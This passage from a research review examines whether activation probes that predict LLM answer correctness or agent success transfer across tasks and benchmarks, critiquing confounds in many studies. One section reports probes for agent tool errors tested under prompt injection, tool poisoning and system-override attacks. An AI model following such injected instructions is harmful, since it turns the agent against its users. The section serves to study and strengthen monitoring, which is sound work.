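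Decision thresholds were also unreliable. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task, using probes trained on the other tasks. The usual threshold accepted 34% on average, and 69% at the 80th percentile of test cases. A form of conformal prediction designed for multiple tasks cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of right answers.

### From statements to questions

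In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results with training and test data that were more alike. They trained probes on simple true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical symbols, and tested them on statements with a different logical form.

Negation is a good test because it reverses a statement's label while changing few words. A probe that responds only to how closely a model associates Paris with France would give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it would rank negated statements backwards. For Llama-2-7B, probes trained on positive statements failed on the negated ones for all six topics. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Stronger models seem to represent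 truth more consistently.

"Succeeded" here only means an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low standard. The test was also not fully zero-shot, because the researchers chose the layer using labelled statements of every form, including negated ones.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of probe also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia, on questions about a passage and on summaries. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the researchers paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty can't explain the result. Probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU, perhaps because simple statements give cleaner training labels. Training on the target dataset therefore doesn't always produce the best probe for it.

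Filtering answers with a probe gave a modest practical gain. When a model answered each TriviaQA question 20 times, 55.3% of the answers were right. One probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, so it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

Bao and colleagues found more transfer than Azizian and colleagues, probably mostly because they tested it between more similar tasks. Nearly all their tests ask whether a claim agrees with known facts or with a given passage. None requires transfer from recalling facts to working out a long calculation, which is where transfer failed for Azizian and colleagues. Both studies find transfer among sets of factual questions, although BioASQ is an exception, since it is also factual but showed little transfer with the other sets. The two groups also judge transfer by different standards. A probe with an AUROC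 of 0.65 where the native probe has 0.85 would be a success for Bao and colleagues and a failure for Azizian and colleagues.

Whether correctness probes transfer can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied probes across three datasets without refitting them, and measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always predicting the more common outcome. Llama's probes kept 81% of this margin under transfer. The average margin became slightly negative for Qwen and strongly negative for Gemma, even though Gemma's probes had the largest margin of the three within a single dataset. Some of Gemma's loss may come from a decision threshold that doesn't suit the new dataset, rather than from the probes ranking answers less accurately.

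### Mathematics and logic

Reasoning models write at length and often produce several intermediate answers before the final one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split this text at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the intermediate answer in each piece as correct or incorrect, and a probe predicted the label from the last layer's activations at the piece's final token. The researchers also considered small neural networks as probes, but tuning often selected a linear one.

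The paper tests how well probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transfer across school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH), harder competition problems (AIME) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic). The AUROCs are below, with the recovered share calculated from them in brackets.

| Source | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 (88%) | 0.69 (63%) | 0.56 (35%) |
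| MATH | 0.83 (103%) | 0.84 | 0.76 (87%) | 0.63 (76%) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (84%) | 0.74 (71%) | 0.81 (103%) | 0.67 |

The paper concludes that the probes transfer between mathematics datasets but not reliably between logic and mathematics. The recovered shares suggest better transfer from logic to mathematics, since the logic probe keeps at least 71% of the available signal on every mathematics set. The probe trained on school word problems does worst on logic, while the one trained on more varied competition problems does much better. AIME's own probe scores 0.80, but the AIME column is the least certain because it rests on 30 problems.

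Calibration was much worse on AIME, where the transferred probes had an error of 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME. This model got about three-quarters of its intermediate answers right on GSM8K and MATH but only 35% on AIME, and this difference probably explains much of the error.

Difficulty could explain much of the transfer here too. Comparing right and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem would test this, but the comparison would need to control for position, because right answers may tend to come later.

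*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) provides evidence that probes transfer within mathematics. It uses a small neural network as a probe to decide when a model should abandon a solution. A probe trained on GSM8K and applied to the much harder OlympiadBench, with its threshold unchanged, did nearly as well as one trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K lost slightly more performance, but the transferred probes beat every baseline in both directions.

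Arithmetic looks more isolated from other tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, average transfer scores were 0.62 to 0.75 among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, but only 0.55 to 0.63 from those tasks to arithmetic. These probes predict whether copying a hidden state corrects a wrong direct answer, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

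### Code

Researchers can control for task difficulty by comparing several programs written for the same task. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) gave models one correct program and three incorrect ones, and chose the program whose activations scored highest along a "correctness" direction.

To find the direction, they paired correct and incorrect programs for the same task and subtracted one program's activation vector from the other's. Principal component analysis then gave the direction along which these differences vary most. They fitted the direction on simple exercises from MBPP+ and tested it on BigCodeBench, whose tasks are longer and use many software libraries. The table shows how often each model's direction picked the correct program. Random choice scored 27.5%.

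| Model | Fitted on BigCodeBench | Fitted on MBPP+, layer chosen on MBPP+ | Fitted on MBPP+, best layer for BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1% | 47.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen | 54.4% | 40.2% | 55.7% |
| CodeLlama | 50.3% | 25.8% | 48.2% |
| OpenCoder | 56.3% | 29.5% | 44.2% |

On average, the zero-shot directions in the middle column recovered about a third of the advantage over random choice. The last column isn't zero-shot, because its layer was chosen using the test data, but the gap between the two columns is still large. For CodeLlama, a direction fitted on simple exercises worked nearly as well as a native one at some layer, but the exercises were a poor guide to which layer that was. An apparent failure to transfer can therefore be partly due to choosing the wrong layer.

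Very small training sets gave erratic results. The researchers also fitted directions on programs written by another Llama model, using only five tasks at a time. Qwen's direction picked the right program 63.0% of the time on HumanEval, a set of interview-style problems, slightly better than its native direction. On BigCodeBench it was right only 12.2% of the time, less than half the rate of random choice.

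Who wrote the programs is also a possible confound. In MBPP+ and both test sets, the correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect ones come from language models. The models can apparently tell them apart by style, since the program to which each model assigned the highest probability was the reference solution only 5 to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench. A direction that detected unusual-looking code could therefore do well on both test sets without detecting correctness.

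The method still helped when ranking a model's own programs, which avoids this problem. On HumanEval, its strongest version raised the share of tasks solved with a single program by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a model trained to rank code.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) likewise finds partial transfer between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. Probes trained on one benchmark stayed well above chance on the other and occasionally beat the probes trained there, but the best performance still required training on the target benchmark. Both benchmarks consist of self-contained programming problems, so they differ much less from each other than writing one function differs from repairing a whole repository.

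## Transfer of forecasts made before the model answers

A probe can also forecast success before the model has written anything. It reads the residual stream at the question's last token, or at one of the few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. If such a forecast transferred to new environments, a user could learn whether a model was likely to manage a task before it generated any output.

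Before the model answers, its activations are the same for every attempt at a prompt, so a probe can at most recover the model's expected success rate on that prompt. If the model samples its answers and each label comes from a single attempt, even a probe that recovers this rate exactly won't have a perfect AUROC, because chance affects each outcome. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of success on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. A probe that recovered these rates exactly would rank 64% of success-failure pairs correctly, tie on 32% and rank 4% backwards, for an AUROC of 0.80.

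Many studies remove the randomness from a model's answers by having it always pick its most probable next token, so each question has one fixed answer. A forecast made before the model answers could then be perfect in principle, but it would still describe the question rather than how an attempt unfolds.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) ran an early test of this kind. It trained classifiers to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. It trained some of them only on the trivia set TriviaQA, then tested them on arithmetic, word problems and short Python functions. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes those results as satisfactory overall but weak on novel tasks. It ran a similar test on open models with a simpler probe.

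### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is a difference-of-means direction, computed from activations recorded before the model gives right and wrong answers. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions only to choose the layer, and found the direction on other TriviaQA questions. Three of the five test sets cover which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The fourth has arithmetic questions such as "What is 531 times 955?", and the fifth is GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

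The baseline is a logistic regression trained on the same TriviaQA labels. Its input is a text embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model, so it does not use the activations of the model that answers the question. The table gives the direction's AUROC, with the baseline's in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 (0.852) | 0.722 (0.630) | 0.732 (0.663) | 0.858 (0.528) | 0.680 (0.623) | 0.534 (0.558) |
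| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 (0.759) | 0.708 (0.583) | 0.880 (0.672) | 0.835 (0.449) | 0.770 (0.568) | 0.499 (0.573) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 (0.807) | 0.800 (0.723) | 0.842 (0.708) | 0.837 (0.400) | 0.586 (0.622) | 0.601 (0.584) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 (0.790) | 0.825 (0.709) | 0.879 (0.663) | 0.847 (0.337) | 0.638 (0.601) | 0.552 (0.576) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 (0.846) | 0.760 (0.673) | 0.880 (0.710) | 0.782 (0.493) | 0.645 (0.638) | 0.579 (0.559) |
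| Ministral 8B | 0.734 (0.789) | 0.680 (0.623) | 0.840 (0.682) | 0.844 (0.454) | 0.670 (0.626) | 0.578 (0.598) |

On TriviaQA, the text baseline outperforms the direction for five of the six models. A more flexible classifier on the same embeddings scores 0.83 to 0.90 and outperforms the direction for all six. Forecasting success on trivia therefore doesn't require activations, but activations help a lot when the questions change. On people and cities, the direction scores 0.06 to 0.22 higher than the baseline, and on sums the baseline is near or below chance.

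The direction isn't always the best predictor outside trivia. The baseline does better on Medals for Qwen. On sums, the confidence that the 70-billion-parameter Llama states as a percentage has an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

The probe and the baseline also differ in both classifier and input. The probe's difference of means has less freedom than the baseline's logistic regression to fit patterns specific to trivia questions, which could account for some of the probe's better transfer. Applying a difference of means to the text embeddings would show how much.

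The direction may mostly measure how familiar the subject of a question is. Among the birth-year questions Mistral answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions that models answered with "I don't know", which counted as wrong, tended to score even lower than other questions they got wrong. A familiarity signal would help predict correct answers about people and cities, but would help less with a word problem about clips sold in April and May, where every word is familiar.

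### Are word problems hard to forecast because they are arithmetic?

The direction trained on TriviaQA predicts success on GSM8K at close to chance for every model. Success on GSM8K is at least moderately predictable, because directions trained on GSM8K itself classify 65 to 67% of questions correctly, apparently with successes and failures weighted equally. Training on about 2,560 TriviaQA questions works as well on trivia as training on the full set, but the GSM8K score stays near chance however many questions the researchers add.

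In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the trivia direction predicts success on plain arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, better than on factual questions about Olympic medals. This counts against their conclusion that factual and arithmetic correctness may have distinct directions. Arithmetic itself is therefore not what separates GSM8K from the other datasets.

GSM8K also differs from the other sets in format. Its questions are several sentences long, and its prompt asks for a "boxed integer" in mathematical typesetting, while the others ask for a plain word or number. Prompt wording can greatly affect transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred only weakly to factual statements, but average AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt also asked the model to assess whether the statement was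 true. Those probes detect whether a statement is true, so the result shows only that format could plausibly affect forecasts too.

The number of steps a question requires may also affect transfer. The three examples in the GSM8K prompt go straight from the question to the boxed answer. The models got only 11 to 44% of the problems right, so they probably copied this format and had to do several calculations without writing any of them down, whereas a question about a sum or a city needs only one calculation or recalled fact. Medals, where the model has to combine a sport, an event and a year, also shows weaker transfer than the other factual sets for most models.

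The choice of layer also explains part of the failure. For the largest Llama, the trivia direction scores 0.499 on GSM8K at layer 76, the best layer for trivia, but 0.625 at layer 32. Across the six models, choosing the best layer for GSM8K raises the range of scores from 0.50–0.60 to 0.55–0.68. That choice uses GSM8K's labels, so the higher scores aren't zero-shot, but they suggest that success on trivia and success on GSM8K are at least slightly related.

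GSM8K changes both the format and the number of steps, so these results can't separate their effects. Two more test sets could help separate them. The first would put the trivia questions into the GSM8K prompt, with boxed answers, and the second would put multi-step problems into the plain prompt as bare expressions, such as "48 + 48/2". If the AUROC fell on the first set, format would be at least partly responsible. If it fell only on the second, the number of steps would be the better explanation.

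### Between mathematics sets, and from mathematics to code

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* covers mathematics and code, using models that write out their reasoning. Its probes are logistic regressions that forecast whether the most common of five sampled answers will be right. The table shows how well they transfer between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how long it reasons.

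| Model | GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.841 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.640 | 0.515 | 0.739 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.845 | 0.662 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.629 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.540 |
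| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.860 | 0.656 |

For the first three models, the transferred probes recover 76–89% of the native probe's advantage over chance. Probes can therefore transfer to GSM8K, even though the trivia direction failed on it.

For GPT-OSS-20B, transfer works much better from MATH to GSM8K than in the other direction, possibly because GSM8K provides too few failures to learn from. In the medium setting, the model solves 93% of GSM8K, which would leave only about 320 failures among the 4,784 training problems. A probe trained on so few would be noisy, and the native GSM8K probe does score lower on its own test set than the MATH probe does. The study also includes AIME, a harder competition, but its 30 test problems are too few to support conclusions about transfer.

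None of these studies trained a predictor on mathematics and tested it on code. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, which lists this among its limitations, trained separate probes for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and did not apply its mathematics probes there. Because the same GPT-OSS-20B model answered both kinds of problem in that study, one could run the missing test without a new method, by applying each probe to the other set's prompts. The closest test is in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which trained a predictor on trivia and tested it on Python functions.

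### General difficulty and the model's own limits

A forecast that transferred from mathematics to code might be detecting problems that are hard for anyone, or problems that are hard for this particular model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares these two kinds of difficulty on problems from a school mathematics competition, using students' results to measure how hard each problem is for humans.

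Linear probes predict human difficulty scores more accurately (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). As GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, the correlation between the probe's forecast and the human scores falls from about 0.65 to 0.45, but the forecast still predicts the model's failures better than the human scores do.

General difficulty is easier to predict from a problem's wording than the model's own success is. A linear model that uses only word frequencies has a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 with the model's success rate. Predictions of general difficulty could also transfer more easily, since long and intricate problems tend to be hard in any domain.

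A researcher could check whether the transferred signal is general difficulty or something specific to the model by training a second probe on the same activations, with another model's successes and failures as labels. If the second probe forecast the first model's results in the new domain just as well as the first probe did, the transferred signal would be general difficulty.

### Long reasoning

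*LLMs Encode Their Failures* also reports that forecasts get worse as a model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe's average AUROC on mathematics falls from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network scores 0.76 at high effort, so the researchers infer that the signal is still present but no longer linear.

The separate results for each dataset don't support this inference well:

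| Dataset | Linear probe, low | Linear probe, high | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe doesn't weaken on MATH, and it beats the neural network on both larger datasets. Most of the drop and all of the neural network's lead come from AIME. The model solves 28 of the 30 AIME problems in the high setting, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranks the only two failures.

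The school competition, which has 2,975 test problems, provides better evidence of some weakening. The linear probe's AUROC there falls from 0.793 to 0.691. The word-frequency baseline also falls, from 0.692 to 0.625, so the remaining failures may just be harder to predict from the question, without any change in the model's representation. The more a model writes, the more its result can depend on what happens after the prompt. This could seriously limit forecasts about agents, whose runs can take dozens of steps.

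### How much the wording of the question explains

A forecast from activations should at least beat a forecast from the text. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on three mathematics datasets, using a small neural network as the probe and BERT, an older language model, as the text classifier. The data are balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of forecasts made before the model has written anything.

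| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: BERT | Mistral-7B: probe | Mistral-7B: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe is more accurate in every comparison, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Each probe was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so these results don't bear on transfer. They show that some forecasts gain little from waiting for the model's solution. On the Olympiad problems, Llama's probe is no more accurate after the full solution (75.9%) than before the first token, but on AQuA the accuracy of Mistral's probe rises to 80.2%.

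Afzal and colleagues also limited every solution to 512 tokens. Llama's Olympiad solutions average about 400 tokens, so some probably failed because they were cut off. A probe could forecast these failures by predicting a long answer, without representing whether the reasoning would be right.

The same concern applies to code. In Di Cicco's study of programs written by Qwen3-4B, the model had at most 1,024 tokens per attempt and failed 60% of the problems on the first try. Some of these problems may have needed more tokens.

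Di Cicco controlled for prompt length, but that is a weak stand-in for what the text reveals. On LiveCodeBench, the source of Di Cicco's problems, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports these AUROCs for forecasting whether at least one of five programs will pass:

| Model | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
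| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Predictions from word frequencies score within 0.06 of the probe's for every model, and slightly higher for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Much of Di Cicco's signal could therefore come from the topic or wording of the problem, and his problems span three difficulty tiers that he did not control for. Shopping requests share little vocabulary with programming problems, so that part of the signal would be unlikely to transfer.

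### New tasks and new types of instruction

Forecasts can also fail to transfer because the probe has learned the success rate of each category of prompt. This may explain an earlier result on whether models follow instructions. *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) combined 100 writing tasks, such as a résumé or a joke, with five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with an exact phrase. A linear probe used the activations at the end of the prompt to forecast whether the reply would follow the instruction.

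The probes worked on new tasks but were close to chance on new types of instruction. The last column below, calculated from the rates in the paper, gives the AUROC of a score that uses only each instruction type's overall success rate.

| Model | New tasks | New instruction types | Score using only the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
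| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that a direction for following instructions holds across tasks but not across types of instruction. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Llama-2-7B included the required keywords 79% of the time but ended with the required phrase only 24% of the time. If the AUROC for new tasks pools all five types, as the description of the split implies, a probe could reach the reported scores just by recognising the type, which would not help it predict success on a new type. Training on more types did not help. With 23 types, the average AUROC on unseen ones was still only 0.44 to 0.57.

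The direction has some effect on behaviour: shifting the activations along it raised the share of instructions followed by 2 to 6 percentage points, while shifts in random directions lowered it. This does not show how much of the forecast comes from recognising the instruction type. Computing AUROC separately within each type, on new tasks, would answer this from the existing data, just as within-task AUROC removes the effect of task difficulty for agents.

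## Transfer between agent tasks and environments

Researchers have tested success probes for agents on new types of task within one environment and on a second benchmark in the same domain. Nobody appears to have tested whether a probe transfers between domains, for example by training it on an agent's coding runs and testing it on the same agent's shopping runs. Some of the highest scores in the tests so far depend on which moments of a run the researchers compared.

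### New types of household task

*Goal-Drift Probes* (ICML 2026) reports that linear probes on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predict "three steps in advance" that a run will fail in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The probes score very high, far above a behavioural baseline, random projections and permuted labels.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.989 |
| Types of task left out of training (average) | 0.99 |
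| Two new collections of runs with different random seeds | 0.88–0.91 |
| A separate set of ALFWorld games | 0.88–0.90 |
| The same method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.97–0.98 |

ALFWorld's task types include cleaning an object, heating it and putting it away. Another probe identifies the task from the activations with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so a success probe could learn which types usually fail, as the probes for following instructions may have done. That wouldn't help on a type the probe has never seen, so it can't explain the 0.99. The probe might still recognise hard tasks within a type.

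Surprisingly, the probe's AUROC fell by about 0.1 on new collections of runs but did not fall on types of task left out of training. The probe may have learned something specific to the first collection, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well it would work on new runs.

The abstract doesn't specify how the researchers count the three steps. If they count back from the end of each run, the test can leak the run's final length, which a live monitor wouldn't have. For example, successful runs might finish between steps 10 and 20, while failed ones continue to a limit of 50. Three steps before the end, the successes would be at steps 7 to 17 and the failures all at step 47, so the step number alone would give an AUROC of 1. If the researchers compared all runs at step 7 instead, the step number would give an AUROC of 0.5.

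To test whether the probe was only tracking step number, the researchers linearly removed step-number information from the activations. AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher at every layer, so a simple step counter is unlikely to explain the probe's performance.

Progress on the task is harder to rule out. An agent that has to put a clean mug in a cabinet will often be holding the mug three steps before it succeeds, but may still be searching for it three steps before it runs out of time. Guo and colleagues found that a linear probe can easily read whether the agent is holding the target object. That information would separate successful runs from failed ones well near the end of a run, but much less well at step 7, when an agent that will eventually succeed may also be searching.

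Ruan and colleagues counted rounds from the start of the run and got an AUROC of 0.815 in ALFWorld with a Qwen model of the same size. *Goal-Drift Probes* counts back from the end, which could explain much of the gap, although the two studies differ in other ways too. Scoring its probe at fixed steps from the start would show whether the counting method is responsible.

The researchers also compared the directions for different ways of failing. Every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.79, which they take as evidence of a single "about-to-fail" axis. But some similarity is automatic if each direction compares one kind of failure with the same successful runs. For example, if one cluster of successes and two clusters of different failures were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the success cluster to the two failure clusters would then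 be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the two kinds of failure would be no more similar to each other than to success.

A cosine of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38 degrees, so if both failure clusters are equally far from success, they are about 0.65 times as far from each other as from success. The failures therefore probably have something in common, but what they share could just be that the agent has made little progress.

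*From Actions to Understanding* includes another test on unfamiliar tasks, this time in ScienceWorld, where they involve new combinations of objects, new layouts or new scientific concepts. Averaged over the four layers and nine steps in the paper, accuracy is 97% on familiar tasks and 88% on unfamiliar ones. Most of the drop comes in steps 7 to 9, where accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is 73 to 80%, compared with at least 92% in steps 2 to 6. The figures for steps 7 to 9 are very uncertain because they probably rest on only a few test cases.

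### The same tools under attack

A probe can also stop working when the tasks and tools stay the same but someone interferes with the agent. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The probes predict whether the agent's next tool call will be wrong, rather than whether the agent will succeed at the whole task.

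The researchers tested the probes on new tasks, both in ordinary use and under three kinds of attack. One was prompt injection, in which the data the agent reads contain malicious instructions. The table gives the AUROC of the same probes in each condition.

| Model | Ordinary use | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 |
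| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning make little difference. System override lowers the score for every model, and for Qwen2.5-14B it removes the signal entirely. Its score of 0.431 is only weak evidence that the probe ranks wrong calls above right ones, because with 309 steps the standard error at chance would be at least 0.033 even if all steps were independent, and steps from the same task are not.

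The errors did not become harder to predict. For the same model, the average uncertainty over the tokens of the tool call predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.736 in ordinary use and 0.758 under system override. This measure has an advantage over the probe because it uses the call itself, while the probe uses only the last token before it. Still, the drop in the probe's score must come from a change in how the activations relate to errors, because the weights stayed the same.

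Researchers could also use these data to test transfer between less similar tasks. Bhandari and Lingthep split the data by task, so the training set normally includes tasks from all four areas. Training on three areas and testing on the fourth would show whether a probe for tool errors transfers from, say, office work and travel to banking.

### From one coding benchmark to another

The most detailed transfer results for agents come from Silva and colleagues, who moved probes between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They ran the same agent software on both benchmarks and collected 22,714 runs by two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,231 tasks. They saved an activation vector for every fifth generated token, 22.4 million in total.

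Their probes read four properties of the current program:

- **well-formedness:** the program parses or compiles
- **full correctness:** it passes the benchmark's tests
- **partial correctness:** it fails fewer tests than the original program did
- **regression:** at least one test that the original program passed now fails

The table compares transferred probes with probes trained on the target benchmark. The brackets show the recovered share, calculated from the paper's AUROCs.

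| Property | Model | Verified, trained on Pro | Verified, trained on Verified | Pro, trained on Verified | Pro, trained on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correctness | Laguna | 0.669 (74%) | 0.727 | 0.645 (63%) | 0.732 |
| Full correctness | Qwen | 0.781 (86%) | 0.828 | 0.767 (80%) | 0.832 |
| Partial correctness | Laguna | 0.615 (55%) | 0.708 | 0.648 (67%) | 0.722 |
| Partial correctness | Qwen | 0.771 (88%) | 0.808 | 0.776 (81%) | 0.841 |
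| Regression | Laguna | 0.620 (67%) | 0.678 | 0.626 (51%) | 0.745 |
| Regression | Qwen | 0.667 (76%) | 0.721 | 0.750 (86%) | 0.792 |
| Well-formedness | Laguna | 0.553 | 0.571 | 0.532 (11%) | 0.779 |
| Well-formedness | Qwen | 0.531 | 0.587 | 0.564 (27%) | 0.737 |

Silva and colleagues summarise the scores for full and partial correctness as 0.71–0.84 before transfer and 0.63–0.78 after, although one transferred probe scores 0.615, below that range. Excluding well-formedness probes, Qwen's probes keep 76 to 88% of the available signal and Laguna's keep 51 to 74%. The probes that work better on their own benchmark also lose less in transfer.

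Each score is the best of five layers. For the transferred probes, the layer was chosen using the target benchmark's labels, so the test isn't strictly zero-shot. This hardly matters here, because using the layer that worked best on the source benchmark would lower the correctness and regression scores by less than 0.03. A bigger concern is that the paper gives no confidence intervals for its transfer results, and its millions of vectors come from only 1,231 tasks, so they are far from independent.

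Silva and colleagues attribute the failure of the well-formedness probes to a difference between the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python, and over 92% of the program versions parse, so the probes have few malformed versions to learn from. SWE-bench Pro includes three more programming languages, and only 52 to 57% of versions are well-formed.

The results for separate layers suggest a further reason. On SWE-bench Pro, Laguna's well-formedness probe reaches 0.760 after the first layer, compared with 0.779 at its best layer. The full-correctness probe reaches only 0.587 after the first layer. Most of the well-formedness signal therefore probably comes from something superficial, such as which language the program is in. If programs in one language fail to compile much more often than programs in another, a probe can score well just by recognising the language, which doesn't help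 on a benchmark with only Python.

The correctness probes could rely on a cue that does transfer. Every token before the agent's first edit has the label 0, because the original program fails the tests. Suppose half of the recorded tokens come before the first edit, and the program passes at half of the remaining tokens. A probe that detects only whether the agent has edited anything gives every passing token a high score. Two-thirds of the failing tokens come before the first edit and get a low score, while the other third tie with the passing ones. The AUROC is

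2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.83

This is as high as the best full-correctness probe's score, although the half-and-half split is invented. The cue would transfer well because it would work on any benchmark where agents start from broken code, but it would be useless to a monitor with access to the agent's edits. The paper's main control, retraining on shuffled labels, can't reveal whether a probe relies on this cue. Scoring only the tokens after the first edit would show how much of the transfer remains without it.

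### Why the early forecasts on these runs are weak

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the SWE-bench Verified runs from the same dataset and found average within-task AUROCs of only about 0.51 during the first ten turns. The two results are compatible because the probes predict different targets, use different parts of the run and are evaluated on different comparisons.

Silva and colleagues probe for whether the program is currently correct, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues forecast the final outcome. Before the first edit, the program fails its tests in every attempt at the task, so a correctness probe can be right every time by classing the program as incorrect. A forecasting probe has to distinguish the attempts that will eventually produce a fix from those that won't.

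The position in the run also matters. On SWE-bench Verified, the median run has 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen, so ten turns are only about a fifth or a quarter of a typical run. Silva and colleagues include tokens from the whole run. By the later steps, the agent has often run its own tests, and the results are in its context. These aren't the benchmark's hidden tests, but their results are good evidence of whether the program works.

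Silva and colleagues also use pooled scores, so part of their AUROC can come from recognising easy tasks or familiar repositories.

The look-ahead probes help to connect the two studies, because their target moves gradually from the present program towards a distant one. For Laguna's full-correctness probes, the approximate AUROCs are:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
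| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

These scores come only from runs of at least 50 steps and exclude the last 50 steps of each. On SWE-bench Verified, even the pooled score is close to chance when the probe predicts far ahead, which is consistent with the weak early forecasts on the same benchmark.

Silva and colleagues describe the ability to predict about 25 steps ahead as the agent's "latent programming horizon". Part of this signal may reflect task difficulty rather than planning. On SWE-bench Pro, the score falls only from 0.65 to 0.60 between 25 and 50 steps ahead. A plan for a particular edit should become much less informative over that distance, but task difficulty stays the same throughout the run. The transfer tests cover only probes for the current program, so they don't show whether the look-ahead signal transfers to another benchmark.

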